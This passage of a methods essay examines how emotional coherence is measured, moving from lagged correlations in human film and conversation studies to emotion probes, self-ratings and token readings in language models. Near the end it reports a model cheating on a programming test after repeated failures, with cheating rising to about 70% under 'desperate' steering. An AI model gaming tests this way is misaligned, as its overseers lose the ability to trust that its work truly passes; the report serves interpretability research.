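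A study of 79 Cypriot students by Constantinou and colleagues (2023) supports the same conclusion. Ignoring sign, the correlation between heart rate and pleasantness was .30 in neutral films, .27 in negative ones and .32 in positive ones, so heart rate was apparently no more coherent during emotion than without it. The result for the frowning muscle was much more believable, with correlations of −.10 in neutral films and −.47 in negative ones. The neutral films show roughly how large a correlation the search can find when viewers feel little emotion, although they may have felt some mild emotion during these films.

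Dropping the sign doesn't necessarily invalidate comparisons between groups. The bias affects meditators, dancers and everyone else, so Sze and colleagues' ordering could be real even if .33 is too high. The ordering would be misleading only if the groups' recordings differed in a way that changes the bias, for example if meditators moved the dial more slowly.

Keeping the sign removes the bias in the average when the recordings are unrelated, because positive and negative errors are equally likely. Picking the largest of the 21 values still pushes each person's correlation away from zero, which makes people look more different from one another than they are. It also exaggerates a weak but real relationship, since the value picked will usually have the same sign as the true correlation. This matters little for the correlations of .73 and .74 in the 2005 study. With 59 women and a standard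 deviation of .38, the standard error of the average is .05, and searching over lags cannot produce a signed average that high from unrelated signals.

Adding more lags to the search can never reduce a person's largest absolute correlation, so some rise is to be expected as the window widens. When Zerwas and colleagues compared windows on their film data, the correlation between experience and behaviour rose from .41 with lags of up to 1 second to .47 with 10 seconds and .48 with 15. For skin conductance, it rose from .37 to .42. Mauss and colleagues take this as support for the usual ten-second window. Some of the rise may well come from delayed responses, but some would be expected without them. A fairer test would choose the lag using half of the participants and measure coherence at that lag in the other half.

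Researchers can also avoid the search entirely. In *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, a registered report, Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026) commit to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They plan to study 120 people in three equal groups: younger adults breathing normal air, younger adults breathing air with about 12% oxygen (equivalent to roughly 4,000 metres of altitude), and older adults breathing normal air. They expect coherence to be lower with age and with low oxygen, because both may make signals from the body less reliable. The study has no results yet.

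Laulan and colleagues' participants will see 120 still pictures for six seconds each and rate each one afterwards. The heart response is the average heart rate in the first four seconds of the picture, compared with the last second before it. This window is the same for every person and picture, so the researchers don't have to choose a lag. They have also fixed the direction they expect, a slowing of the heart. A pause of five to seven seconds before each picture lets the previous response partly fade. However, a six-second picture can't reproduce the slow build-up of feeling in a film. During the sad film in Lohani and colleagues' study, older adults had higher coherence between feeling and heartbeat than younger ones, the opposite of what the new study predicts overall. If older people do show lower coherence with the pictures, we won't know whether the two studies differ because of the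 type of emotion or the type of stimulus.

### How much five minutes can tell us

The amount of information in 300 seconds of readings depends on how similar neighbouring readings are. Lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and itself one second earlier, measures this similarity.

To see what this does to a cross-correlation, let ρₓ(j) and ρᵧ(j) be the autocorrelations of the two series at a distance of j seconds. For long, unrelated series, the variance of r is approximately

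(1/n)[1 + 2ρₓ(1)ρᵧ(1) + 2ρₓ(2)ρᵧ(2) + …]

If the autocorrelation falls by a constant factor each second, ρₓ for one series and ρᵧ for the other, this sum has a simple form. The series then carry as much information about r as the following number of independent pairs:

effective n = n(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ)

With n = 300 and both factors at .95, the effective n is 300 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 15. The standard error of the correlation is then 1/√15, or about .26, whereas a naive calculation would give .06. Even without a search over lags, one person's correlation would need to reach about .51 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with .11 if the 300 seconds were independent.

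The next table shows how autocorrelation affects two unrelated 300-second series. The values in the last two columns are approximate.

| Lag-one autocorrelation of both series | Effective n | Standard error | Average absolute correlation at lag 0 | Average largest absolute correlation over 21 lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | .06 | .05 | .13 |
| .8 | 66 | .12 | .10 | .19 |
| .95 | 15 | .26 | .20 | .28 |

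At .95, most of the .28 average comes from having so few effective observations. Searching over the 21 lags adds less, because correlations at neighbouring lags are nearly the same, so it gives far fewer than 21 independent chances of a high correlation.

Sze and colleagues' .33 is not far above this .28, but the two are not directly comparable, since four clips would give a longer recording and heartbeats vary quickly. If either series has no autocorrelation, the product ρₓρᵧ is zero and the effective n stays at 300. The effective n falls most when both series drift, as with skin conductance and a dial that a viewer seldom moves. This could explain why the values for skin conductance during the speech were so extreme.

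Taking readings more often barely raises the effective n. If we take a reading every five seconds from the series in the bottom row, there are only 60 readings, but neighbouring ones correlate .77 instead of .95, so the effective n is still 15. Even 20 readings, one every fifteen seconds, have an effective n of about 13. Zerwas and colleagues found something similar in real data. The correlation between experience and behaviour was .47 with readings every one, two or five seconds and .40 with readings every ten or fifteen. For skin conductance, the correlation rose a little, from .40 with one-second readings to .45 with fifteen-second ones, perhaps because averaging removed noise.

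Smoothing also adds autocorrelation. A three-second moving average of pure noise gives neighbouring values a correlation of .67. Two unrelated series of 300 such values have an effective n of about 142. Smoothing may still be worthwhile if it removes more noise than information, but any calculation of the standard error has to account for it.

Low effective n makes individual scores unreliable even when the group average is reliable. Testing whether coherence predicts well-being requires accurate individual scores, and a longer film with more changes of mood would improve these more than a faster sensor would. More participants would improve only the average and comparisons between groups. Laulan and colleagues calculate that with 40 people in each group, they can reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.63 standard deviations.

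### When the mean keeps changing

The formula for effective n assumes that each series is stationary, meaning that its average, variance and autocorrelation stay the same throughout. A film designed to make people laugh and then feel sad violates this assumption, because each viewer's average feeling changes between scenes and some scenes produce larger swings than others.

Citing Butler and colleagues, Mauss and colleagues see cross-correlations as useful because they pick up several kinds of agreement at once, including shared levels, slopes, cycles and momentary changes. They also value cross-correlations for allowing lags and giving a separate result for each pair of measures. Methods that combine all the measures into one index can't show, for example, that a person's facial expressions match their feelings but their heart activity doesn't.

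Cross-correlation includes changes that two series share, even when those changes have unrelated causes. Two series that both rise steadily have a correlation of +1, whatever made them rise. If a viewer grows sadder over five minutes and her fingers grow colder because the room is chilly, the cross-correlation will show almost perfect negative coherence between sadness and finger temperature. So although cross-correlation can be computed from non-stationary series, the usual standard errors may not be valid for them.

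Economists and engineers often deal with drift by subtracting each value from the next and correlating the changes. With emotion, this can remove the response we want to measure. If a film makes someone gradually sadder and their face gradually falls, the slow change is the emotional response, and what remains after subtraction may be mostly small movements of the dial. A researcher can report the correlation both with and without the drift. If it disappears when the drift is removed, the evidence for coherence rests on the few slow changes each person provides.

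Regular cycles cause a related problem. If two signals both rise and fall every sixteen seconds, shifting one by eight seconds turns a correlation of .6 into −.6. A ten-second window contains both values, and which is further from zero depends on chance. Butler and colleagues therefore checked the data for regular cycles when choosing their window, and used a six-second window for the time between heartbeats and a ten-second window for other measures.

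### Surrogate series and dynamic models

A surrogate series is an artificial version of a recording that keeps features such as its autocorrelation but breaks its timing relative to the other recording. The simplest way to make one is to shift one recording by a large amount and move the part that runs past the end to the beginning. In a 300-second film, whole-second shifts from 30 to 270 seconds give 241 surrogates. The researcher applies the same procedure to each one, including searching over 21 lags and choosing the largest value.

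If a woman's largest absolute correlation was .35 and 60 of the 241 surrogates reached at least that, the p-value is (60 + 1)/(241 + 1), or about .25, so her correlation would be unremarkable. This comparison accounts for both lag selection and autocorrelation without the formula above. It can't make up for limited data, though, because neighbouring shifts give very similar surrogates and a film with only three scenes offers few truly different arrangements.

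Another kind of surrogate splits the recording into waves of different lengths, moves each wave by a random amount and adds them together again. This preserves the autocorrelation but spreads the variation evenly over the film, so it works better for a recording that behaves much the same way throughout than for one with a single sad scene in the middle. Neither kind of surrogate can distinguish a connection between a person's feelings and face from separate reactions to the same film. Making that distinction requires pairing one person's feelings with another person's face.

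A dynamic multilevel model asks a different question, which is whether someone's feeling now helps to predict their face a second later, once we know what their face is doing now. For person i at second t,

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + φᵢyᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + βᵢxᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + eᵢₜ

where y is behaviour and x is experience. The coefficient φ measures how far the face carries over from one second to the next, and β measures what the feeling adds. Both can differ between people. The model estimates everyone together and pulls the least certain individual values towards the average, so a person with a noisy recording is less likely to appear as an extreme case. A second equation with x and y swapped tests whether the face predicts later feelings.

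β is not directly comparable with a cross-correlation, because a small β can add up to a large effect when φ is high. Suppose φ is 0.9 and β is 0.1. If the feeling rises by one point and stays there, the face rises by 0.1 after one second, 0.19 after two, 0.271 after three, and eventually 0.1/(1 − 0.9), or one whole point. The model can also give a small β where the cross-correlation is large, because it attributes much of any slow shared change to carry-over. In its basic form, it assumes that φ and β stay constant through the film, which is doubtful if people respond differently to funny and sad scenes. And if a third influence, such as the film itself, affects both the feeling and the face, the feeling can predict the face without causing it.

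### What another system would have to provide

To use this procedure on anything other than a person, a researcher first needs measures with similar timescales. Even in people, the timescales differ. Heart rate has a new value with each beat, one measure of heart rate variability has a new value with each breath (every three to five seconds), and the stress hormone cortisol takes at least five minutes to respond in saliva. No ten-second window could align cortisol with a rating dial. Researchers can fill in missing seconds by drawing a smooth curve between readings, but the extra points contain no new information.

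The measures should also describe the same moments. A rating given after a film relies on memory and combines several moments. People giving a speech can't turn a dial, so researchers sometimes film them and ask them to rate their feelings while watching the recording. This gives a rating for every second, but the ratings still rely on memory.

The system's state also has to vary enough during the recording. If a viewer moves the dial only once, the result depends on whatever else changed at about the same time. Several rises and falls test coherence better than a single switch from calm to emotional, because each one is another chance to check whether the components change together.

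Researchers should base the lag window on how the system works and fix it before looking at the correlations. The window has to cover delays in the responses and in their measurement, such as the time a coder takes to notice a smile and turn the dial. The ten seconds used for films come from beliefs about how long human emotions last and how quickly sweat glands respond, which give no reason to choose ten tokens or ten turns for a language model.

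## Turn-by-turn correlations in conversations

A film plays the same way regardless of the viewer's expression, but a conversation partner reacts to it. If Anna looks upset, the other person may comfort her, which changes what she feels next. She therefore helps create the situation she is responding to. The same is true of a language model in a conversation, because each user message depends partly on the model's last reply.

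Butler and colleagues studied 186 women students who discussed an upsetting film with strangers. According to Mauss and colleagues, the women rated how negative or positive they felt on a dial, and coders rated positive and negative behaviour separately. The researchers also recorded blood pressure, skin conductance and the time between heartbeats. For these bodily measures, they used only the strength of the feeling, not whether it was pleasant.

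Feelings correlated .12 with positive behaviour and −.13 with negative behaviour. The strength of the feeling correlated .13 with blood pressure, .07 with skin conductance and −.08 with the time between heartbeats, which shortens as the heart speeds up. The average absolute correlation was .13 for behaviour and .09 for physiology.

Even these low values may be too high, because Butler and colleagues took the most positive correlation across lags for some pairs of measures and the most negative for others. With two unrelated recordings of 300 independent seconds each, the most positive of 21 correlations averages about .11, so an average of .13 is weak evidence of any coherence. A longer conversation would lower the .11 figure, and slow drift in the recordings would raise it.

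The differences between experimental conditions are better evidence. According to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*, the researchers told one woman in some pairs to hide her feelings from her partner, and one woman in other pairs to look on the bright side. Control pairs received neither instruction. Feelings were more closely related to heartbeat and to both kinds of behaviour in the control condition than under the instruction to hide them. The search over lags was the same in both conditions, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. The average of .13 covers all the conditions, so it includes women who were trying to hide their feelings.

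### Ratings hours apart

A researcher who studies conversations with a language model usually has one rating per turn, rather than the one per second that a dial gives. The nearest human equivalent is a study in which people report how they feel at intervals during daily life. *Capturing emotion coherence in daily life* (2021) collected such reports for four weeks while participants wore devices that recorded their physiology. On average, experience and physiology cohered within individuals, but the strength of this coherence varied substantially from person to person.

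Ratings taken hours apart are much closer to independent than ratings taken a second apart, and participants give many of them over four weeks. But researchers control very little of what happens between ratings. A participant's heart may be beating fast, for example, because she has just climbed the stairs. In a conversation, by contrast, the researcher has a complete record of what happened, but each turn depends directly on the one before, and there may be only ten turns.

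The daily-life study found no credible link between a person's coherence and their well-being. In the film and speech study by Zerwas and colleagues, coherence between feeling and behaviour during the film correlated .27 with well-being six months later, but coherence during the speech correlated −.05. Coherence may matter less outside the laboratory, or individual scores from uncontrolled situations may be noisier.

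### Eight models and 800 conversations

Martorell and Bianchi provide the most detailed turn-by-turn evidence for language models. Their eight models (three LLaMA, four Gemma and one Qwen) range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. They ran 100 ten-turn conversations with each model, where a turn is a user message and the model's reply.

The researchers instructed another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play the user, stay on a given topic, write short messages and ask nothing about the assistant. Sixty topics were everyday matters such as baking sourdough bread. The researchers wrote the other 40, such as a rough performance review, to bring out particular states. These 40 topics widened the range of states in the conversations, which tends to raise a correlation, as with the weddings and funerals.

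They measured four states, each with its own probe and its own rating question:

- wellbeing, from sad to happy
- interest, from bored to interested
- focus, from distracted to focused
- impulsivity, from planning to impulsive

In one conversation, the user asks LLaMA 8B how to decide what to get rid of before moving to a new city, and the model suggests sorting everything into three piles. In the original conversation, the user then asks about sentimental items. In a branch that splits off at this point, the user instead asks the model to rate its happiness, and the rating is 5.29.

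The researchers took four probe readings around this point. The reading before the question is the average score over the reply about the three piles. The reading after the question comes from the token that opens the answer on the branch, the same position from which the model computes the rating. As controls, they took readings at the token that opens the reply about the three piles and at the token that opens the next reply in the original conversation. The last reading differs from the one after the question only in the user message just before it.

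### The statistical model, term by term

For each state, Martorell and Bianchi fitted this mixed model to the ratings:

rₘₖₜ = β₀ₘ + β₁ₘ log t + β₂ₘzₘₖₜ + uₘₖ + vₘₖ log t + wₖ + εₘₖₜ

Here rₘₖₜ is the rating that model m gives at turn t of its conversation on topic k. The terms on the right are as follows.

- β₀ₘ is the model's general level, since some models pick higher numbers than others.
- β₁ₘ log t is the drift that the model's conversations have in common. The logarithm rises by 0.69 between turns 1 and 2 but by only 0.11 between turns 9 and 10, so this term describes a change that is fast at first and then slows down. The total drift from turn 1 to turn 10 is β₁ₘ × log 10, or 2.3β₁ₘ.
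- zₘₖₜ is the probe score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each model. Its coefficient β₂ₘ is the association between rating and probe score.
- uₘₖ and vₘₖ let each conversation have its own level and its own drift.
- wₖ is the effect of the topic on all eight models. A conversation about a rejected application might lower every model's happiness rating, for example.
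- εₘₖₜ is whatever remains.

Because the equation includes the drift, β₂ₘ measures whether the rating is higher than the trend predicts on turns where the probe score is high. The researchers express it in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score.

The coefficient partly reflects differences between conversations, because the researchers did not subtract each conversation's average from z, but these differences probably contribute little. If half the variation in probe scores lies between conversations, and ratings vary about as much between conversations as within them, the relation between conversations gets roughly a twelfth of the weight.

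### Opposite drifts and weak associations

The table gives averages over the eight models. The associations are the values of β₂, with the probe read before or after the question.

| State | Change in rating from turn 1 to 10 (points) | Change in probe score from turn 1 to 10 (standard deviations) | Association before the question | Association after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | .11 | .33 |
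| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | .02 | .27 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | .03 | .09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | .03 | .09 |

In three of the four states, the models gave higher ratings as the conversation went on while their probe scores fell. LLaMA 8B's happiness rating, for example, rose by 1.44 points while its probe score fell by 0.86 standard deviations.

Removing these drifts changes the results considerably. Wellbeing has a positive association before the question in all eight models when the drift term is included, but a significantly negative one in LLaMA 8B and Gemma 4B when it is left out. Across all 32 combinations of model and state, 7 associations are significantly positive and 11 are significantly negative without the drift term.

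It isn't clear which analysis is right, because removing the drift may also remove the response itself, as with the films. But much of the fall in probe scores happens between the first and second turns. From turn 2 to turn 10, the wellbeing score falls by only 0.17 standard deviations, and the focus score no longer changes significantly. The first reply may just differ in style from later ones, perhaps with a warmer greeting, in which case the fall would be weak evidence of how the model's state develops.

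With the drift removed, the association before the question is weak. It is consistently positive across the models only for wellbeing. For the other three states, 9 of the 24 associations are significant, and 2 of those 9 are negative.

After the question, the association is positive and significant in 19 of the 32 combinations, compared with 13 before it. In those combinations, the probe explains an average of 13.6% of the variance in ratings after the question (a correlation of about .37) and 2.0% before it (about .14). Averaging only over significant results inflates both percentages, which fall to 8.4% and 1.0% over all 32 combinations.

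The associations behind these averages differed widely between models. For interest, the association after the question was .88 in LLaMA 8B and −.09 in Gemma 4B. Larger models did not have stronger associations before the question.

The .11 for wellbeing is not directly comparable with the values for people talking to a stranger, because Butler and colleagues searched for the best lag, whereas Martorell and Bianchi paired measures from the same turn and adjusted for drift. The language model study also has no separate score for expressed emotion, such as a judge's rating of each reply, so it has no direct counterpart to the human correlation between experience and behaviour. The probe score averaged over a reply may partly substitute for such a score, since Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their probes could be measuring something close to expressed emotion.

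### Why the timing matters

The reading before the question averages a whole reply, while the reading after it uses a single token. The control readings rule out this difference as the explanation for the stronger association after the question, because they also use single tokens and their associations are clearly weaker. For wellbeing, the association is .14 at the token that opens the earlier reply and .04 at the token that opens the next one. For the other three states, both controls are between −.02 and .04.

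Poor probes might also explain the weak association before the question. To test the probes, the researchers had the models answer a user message in the happiest or saddest way possible, then removed that instruction and scored the reply. In the median model, the happy replies scored 3.1 standard deviations higher than the sad ones, and the probes for the other states also passed in nearly every case. However, a probe that separates deliberately happy replies from deliberately sad ones can still be a noisy measure of the small differences between ordinary replies.

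Another possibility is that the question and the probe concern different moments, since the question is about how the model feels "right now" and the probe covers the previous reply. Asking instead how happy the model felt while writing that reply made little difference. The association with the earlier probe score rose by .05 at most and never exceeded .11.

### Asking changes the probe score

To measure how the question affects the readings, Martorell and Bianchi compared the reading after it with the reading at the start of the next ordinary reply. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question unrelated to emotion, about the length of the previous response, also shifted the scores by 3.1 standard deviations. After either question, the average scores moved towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive.

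The researchers describe this as a change in the model's state, but part of it may be a response to the answer format. The model had to answer every question with only a number. The interest probe contrasts curious replies with bored ones, and the model was instructed to keep the bored ones minimal. A model about to write a single digit could therefore score as bored because its answer will be short. Interest had the largest average shift, 5.3 standard deviations, which fits this explanation. A rating question that allowed a full sentence would test it.

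The happiness question weakens the correlation because it changes which probe scores are high and which are low. If it only lowered every score by exactly 3.1, r would be the same. Readings at the start of consecutive replies have a median correlation of .50. Readings taken after the happiness question, or after any of the other three rating questions, have a median correlation of only .12 with the start of the next reply.

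We can check how far this accounts for the results. If the rating depends only on the state after the question, its correlation with any other state should equal its correlation with the state after the question multiplied by the correlation between the two states. For wellbeing, these correlations are about .33 and .17, so the expected correlation between the rating and the state at the start of the next reply is about .06. The actual correlation is .04. This check is rough because it multiplies averages over eight different models, but the result is what we would expect if the rating were related to the state of the ongoing conversation only through the state after the question.

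Some of the earlier state survives the question. Across conversations at the same turn, the correlation between ratings and probe scores after the question rose from .14 at turn 1 to .30 in turns 7 to 10. If the question erased everything before it, this correlation should not change with the length of the conversation.

### Asking people

Researchers have the same worry about people. In the 2005 film study, women with and without a rating dial did not differ significantly, but some differences were as large as 0.54 standard deviations, so the comparison is weak evidence that rating had no effect.

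Other studies, cited by Martorell and Bianchi, have found effects. Kassam and Mendes (2013) found that asking people to report an emotion can change their physiological response to it. In a brain-imaging study by Lieberman and colleagues (2007), putting feelings into words reduced the response to emotional material in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in reactions to threat and other emotional events.

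The values 0.54 and 3.1 are not on a common scale. The first is a difference between groups of women, scaled by the variation between people. The second is a difference between two continuations of the same conversation, scaled by the variation in one model's probe scores across turns and conversations. Asking for a rating might also affect people and models differently. Turning a dial may make a woman more aware of her amusement while the film continues to amuse her, whereas the rating question interrupts the model's conversation with a new task.

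### What a branch protects

Asking for each rating in a separate branch keeps the question and its answer out of every later turn, which is not possible with a person. Without branches, the model might repeat an earlier number, and the ratings would look stable regardless of how the probe scores changed. Branches also let the researchers ask several questions at the same point, so they could compare the happiness question with the one about length.

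Asking for the rating in a branch leaves the original conversation undisturbed, but the question always affects the activations that produce the rating, because the model has to process the question before it can answer.

In principle, the model could still report its earlier state, because attention gives it access to the activations stored during the previous reply. Something like this seems to happen with confidence. Martorell and Bianchi cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while writing an answer and keeps it until someone asks. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence of this for emotion ratings. In LLaMA 3B, steering only the previous reply barely changed the rating that followed.

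A study should therefore pair the rating from the branch with a probe score from the original conversation. It should also try several question formats, because a result found using only one-digit answers may depend on that format.

### Studies with a probe only after the question

According to Martorell and Bianchi, few studies have compared a model's self-reports with an internal measure of the same state, and those that did took the internal measure after asking the question. One is the welfare assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), which compared numerical ratings of sentiment with emotion probes and found at most moderate correlations.

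Such a correlation estimates how well the rating matches the activations that are about to produce it. It is useful for finding out whether a model uses an emotion direction when it generates a number. But the probe may be picking up the number itself, because a model that is about to write 8 must already represent a high answer in some form. A moderate correlation therefore doesn't show how well the rating reflects the model's state during the conversation. In the eight smaller models, the association averaged .33 after the question and .11 before it.

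The later reading does not set a reliable upper limit. In Gemma 12B, the association for wellbeing was .18 before the question and −.08 after it. We also cannot assume that Anthropic's models behave like models with 27 billion parameters or fewer. The shift caused by the question shrank slightly as model size increased, by 0.28 standard deviations per doubling in the LLaMA family and 0.11 in the Gemma family. At the Gemma rate, a shift of 3 standard deviations would take 27 doublings to disappear.

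In *No reliable evidence of self-reported sentience in small large language models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) also measured activations after the question. They studied whether models deny being sentient, not how they rate an emotion, so the study has no coherence coefficient to compare with the others. The models did deny being sentient, and classifiers trained on their activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Timing still matters here, because a classifier applied to activations after the question tests what the model represents while answering, which may differ from what it represented earlier.

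### Can one conversation have its own correlation?

If we treat each conversation as a subject, we would like to compute a separate correlation for each, as the film studies do for each viewer. Ten turns are too few to estimate that correlation precisely. With ten independent pairs, a correlation has to reach .63 to be significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .33 runs from −.38 to .79.

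Turns are not independent either. If neighbouring turns correlate .5 in both rating and probe score, the formula for film recordings gives an effective n of 10 × 0.75/1.25, or 6, and the threshold rises to .81. That formula is only approximate for such a short series. The .50 correlation between consecutive replies also includes lasting differences between conversations, so turns within one conversation may correlate less. But removing the drift uses up some of the limited information in ten turns.

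Searching over lags would make chance correlations even larger. Shifting one ten-turn series by three turns leaves only seven pairs. If two such series were unrelated, their largest absolute correlation over lags from −3 to +3 would average more than .5.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation in a single conversation, a researcher would need about 70 independent turns if the correlation is .33 and about 650 if it is .11. If neighbouring turns are correlated at .5, those numbers rise to roughly 115 and 1,100. A conversation that long would probably change topic and tone several times, so a single correlation might not describe it well.

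Many short conversations can give an accurate average correlation. If a hundred ten-turn conversations each give a correlation with a standard error of about .38 on Fisher's scale, their average has a standard error of about .04. The individual correlations would still be misleading. Even if every conversation had a true correlation of .1, the lowest and highest of the hundred would typically be about −.7 and .8, and a reader might conclude that ratings and probe values are positively correlated in some conversations and negatively correlated in others.

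To find out whether coherence really differs between conversations, the researcher has to subtract the variance expected by chance from the observed variance of the correlations. Unrelated series with ten independent pairs give correlations with a standard deviation of .33. If the observed correlations had a standard deviation of .40, the standard deviation of the true differences would be about √(.40² − .33²), or .23. A mixed model can estimate this variation in one step by giving each conversation its own slope on the probe score. Martorell and Bianchi's model assumes the same slope for all conversations with a given language model, so it can't show how much coherence varies between them.

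Researchers can also learn more about a single conversation by branching it, which is impossible in studies of people. They could stop before the sixth reply, sample fifty versions of it and ask for a rating after each. The result would be fifty pairs of probe score and rating with the same history, so a correlation above about .28 would be significant. This correlation over samples would measure whether the rating varies with the probe score at that point in the conversation. Testing whether the two rise and fall together from turn to turn would still require more turns.

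## Token-by-token readings inside one response

Ten turns are too few to estimate a separate correlation for each conversation, but a single reply can have hundreds of token positions. A 300-token reply provides as many readings as the five-minute film in the 2005 study had seconds. The readings are also immediate, whereas sweat takes seconds to reach an electrode. In principle, one could treat each token position as a second of film and apply the same procedure.

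Token-by-token readings only partly resemble second-by-second readings from a person watching a film, because the model's output becomes part of its input. If the model writes a gloomy sentence, it processes that sentence as part of the text from then on, whereas a viewer's laughter does not change the next scene. Each token is therefore behaviour when the model generates it and part of the situation afterwards. Tokens also vary much more than seconds do, since one may be "devastated" and the next a comma.

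### What each position provides

Running the model once over a saved reply gives a probe score for every token and the probabilities of each possible next token. These probabilities can include emotional words that were not sampled. After "I was", for example, the model might give "delighted" a probability of 30% and "upset" 10%, but the reply will contain at most one of them at that position. At most positions, no emotional word is likely, so the probabilities provide little information about emotion.

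Ratings are harder to get. Collecting 300 of them would take 300 branches, each cutting the reply off at a different token and adding the question. Most branches would stop mid-sentence, and the interruption might affect the rating. Branching only at the ends of sentences avoids this and needs perhaps fifteen branches. As in the turn-by-turn design, the researcher should pair each rating with a probe score from the uninterrupted text.

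A judge needs at least a clause, and usually a sentence, to score expressed emotion, because a word like "happy" contributes something different to "I'm happy to help", "I'm not happy" and "she pretended to be happy". A reply with 300 probe scores may therefore have only 15 separate scores for expressed emotion. Copying each sentence's score to all of its tokens would make the two series equally long without adding any information.

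### Probes that lead or trail the text

Let sₜ be the probe score at position t and eₜ the emotion the text expresses there. As in the film studies, r(k) is the correlation of sₜ with eₜ₊ₖ, so the probe leads the text when k is positive.

In a standard autoregressive model (one that writes from left to right), activations never depend on later tokens. If a probe's readings change after the text does, they may only reflect words already written. Readings that change before the text does can't reflect the later words, so they may be predicting them.

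However, a positive correlation at a lead is weak evidence of prediction. Suppose the probe only copies the emotion of the current words, so that sₜ = eₜ. If emotion in the text has an autocorrelation of .9 between adjacent tokens, and this shrinks by the same factor with each additional token, the probe score will correlate .9⁵ = .59 with the emotion of the text both five tokens later and five tokens earlier. A probe that predicts later text should have a higher correlation at +5 than at −5, so the difference between the two correlations is more informative than either one alone.

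The judge can create such a difference by accident. If it reads the preceding sentences and its score for a cheerful sentence still partly reflects the gloomy one before, the text series will lag and the probe will seem early.

Even real anticipation doesn't show that the probed state influences the text. A model that reads "I'm sorry to have to tell you" in a letter it didn't write can predict bad news, and its "sad" score may rise before the news arrives. For comparison, researchers could run the same probe over text from another writer. If the score rises just as early there, the early rise probably reflects how predictable the text is. An earlier rise in the model's own replies would be more interesting, but models may also predict their own text more easily.

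Ordinary sampling can test whether the text influences the probed state. If a reply has reached "The news was" and the software samples the next word many times, any difference in later probe scores must come from the sampled word and the text after it. The probe score at "was" is the same in every continuation, so testing whether the probed state influences the text requires steering.

### Token type, position and averaging

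Probe scores often jump between neighbouring tokens for reasons that have little to do with emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* located the strongest reading of each of 171 emotion directions in about 47,000 documents. For 36 of the emotions, that reading fell on a digit, typically inside a placeholder such as "NAME_1" that had replaced a person's name. The study also checked the twenty documents with the highest readings for each emotion. Across all emotions, 148 of these documents contained the emotion's own word, but the peak fell on that word in only 9.

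The directions worked better over longer stretches of text, and the passages around the peaks usually fit the emotion. The peaks may not be entirely accidental either, since Tigges and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that models summarise some of a text's sentiment at punctuation and names.

If a probe score jumps at every full stop and sentences are about twenty tokens long, the series will have a twenty-token cycle. Shifting it by ten tokens could reverse the sign of a correlation, as can happen with regular cycles in physiological recordings. A researcher can reduce this problem by measuring the average probe score for each common token in neutral text and subtracting that average from the token's score in the response.

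Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Priors in Time*, that the autocorrelation of activations in two language models depended on how far into the text a token was. With 500 earlier tokens as context, up to 80% of the variance in the activations at a position lay within the space that the earlier activations spanned. These results concern the full list of activations, and a single probe score may behave differently. They still give good reason to doubt that a probe series is stationary, or that 300 tokens provide close to 300 independent observations.

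Averaging the probe score over several tokens removes much of the noise from token type. Suppose the emotional part of the score has a variance of 1 and stays constant for twenty tokens, while each token adds independent noise with a variance of 4. A single reading correlates 1/√5 = .45 with the emotional part, but the average of twenty readings correlates 1/√1.2 = .91. If the noise at neighbouring tokens is positively correlated, the gain will be smaller.

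A moving average also adds autocorrelation, as it did with the film recordings. Smoothing two unrelated series of noise with a twenty-token window gives each a lag-one autocorrelation of .95. A 300-token reply then provides about as much information about their correlation as 22 independent pairs would. Centring the window on the current token makes the order of events harder to determine, because the average includes ten tokens that the model has not yet written.

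Averaging the readings over a whole reply removes even more noise, but it hides changes within the reply. A message that begins with condolences and ends with cheerful encouragement may have the same average as one that is neutral throughout.

A single reading sometimes works about as well as an average over the whole reply. In the conversations that Martorell and Bianchi studied, happiness ratings were about as closely associated with the score at the token that opened the preceding reply as with the average score over that reply. The opening token has the same form every time, so differences in token type add no noise. Its score is better suited to studying what the model has prepared to write, while the average is better suited to studying what it wrote.

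### The emotion at the current position

Sofroniew and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence about individual token positions. They derived their emotion directions from stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts. The researchers left the first 49 tokens of each story out of the average activations because the emotion might not be clear that early.

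They also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main patterns of variation (enough to account for half the variance), and removed them from the emotion directions. This reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token. The directions still came from averages over long passages, which is a reason to be cautious about any single-token reading.

Most of their readings come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. To see what the directions track, they compared prompts that differed by only a word or so. In one pair, a user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announces an anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the "happy" scores differed mainly at the changed word. In late layers, a smaller difference persisted through the description of the party and became large at the colon after "Assistant",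 just before the reply.

Negation showed a similar change across layers. In early layers, the score at an emotion word was high whether the user was feeling the emotion or "not feeling" it. By the late layers, the score had fallen almost to zero in the negated version. Whether a probe leads or trails in a cross-correlation may therefore depend on its layer. A probe in an early layer should mostly follow the current word, while one in a late layer may relate more to what comes next.

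Some changes in emotion scores within long responses resemble the rises and falls in a film study. In one transcript, a user asks about an attached contract, but no file is attached. The "surprised" score stays low during the request, then jumps in the model's hidden reasoning, where the model writes that it can't see a file. In another, the "desperate" score rises as the model repeatedly fails a programming test and drops after it finds a way to cheat. The researchers chose these examples from transcripts with high scores for the emotion concerned, so the examples show that such changes can happen but not how often.

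Steering in the same programming tasks also showed that an emotion direction can affect a model's actions without changing its tone. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered most strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered most strongly towards it. Yet in one example with "desperate" steering, the model cheated without clear signs of emotion in its text. A judge scoring only the tone would have missed the change in behaviour, so a low correlation between a probe and expressed emotion doesn't mean that the direction has no effect.

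### Before and during a reply

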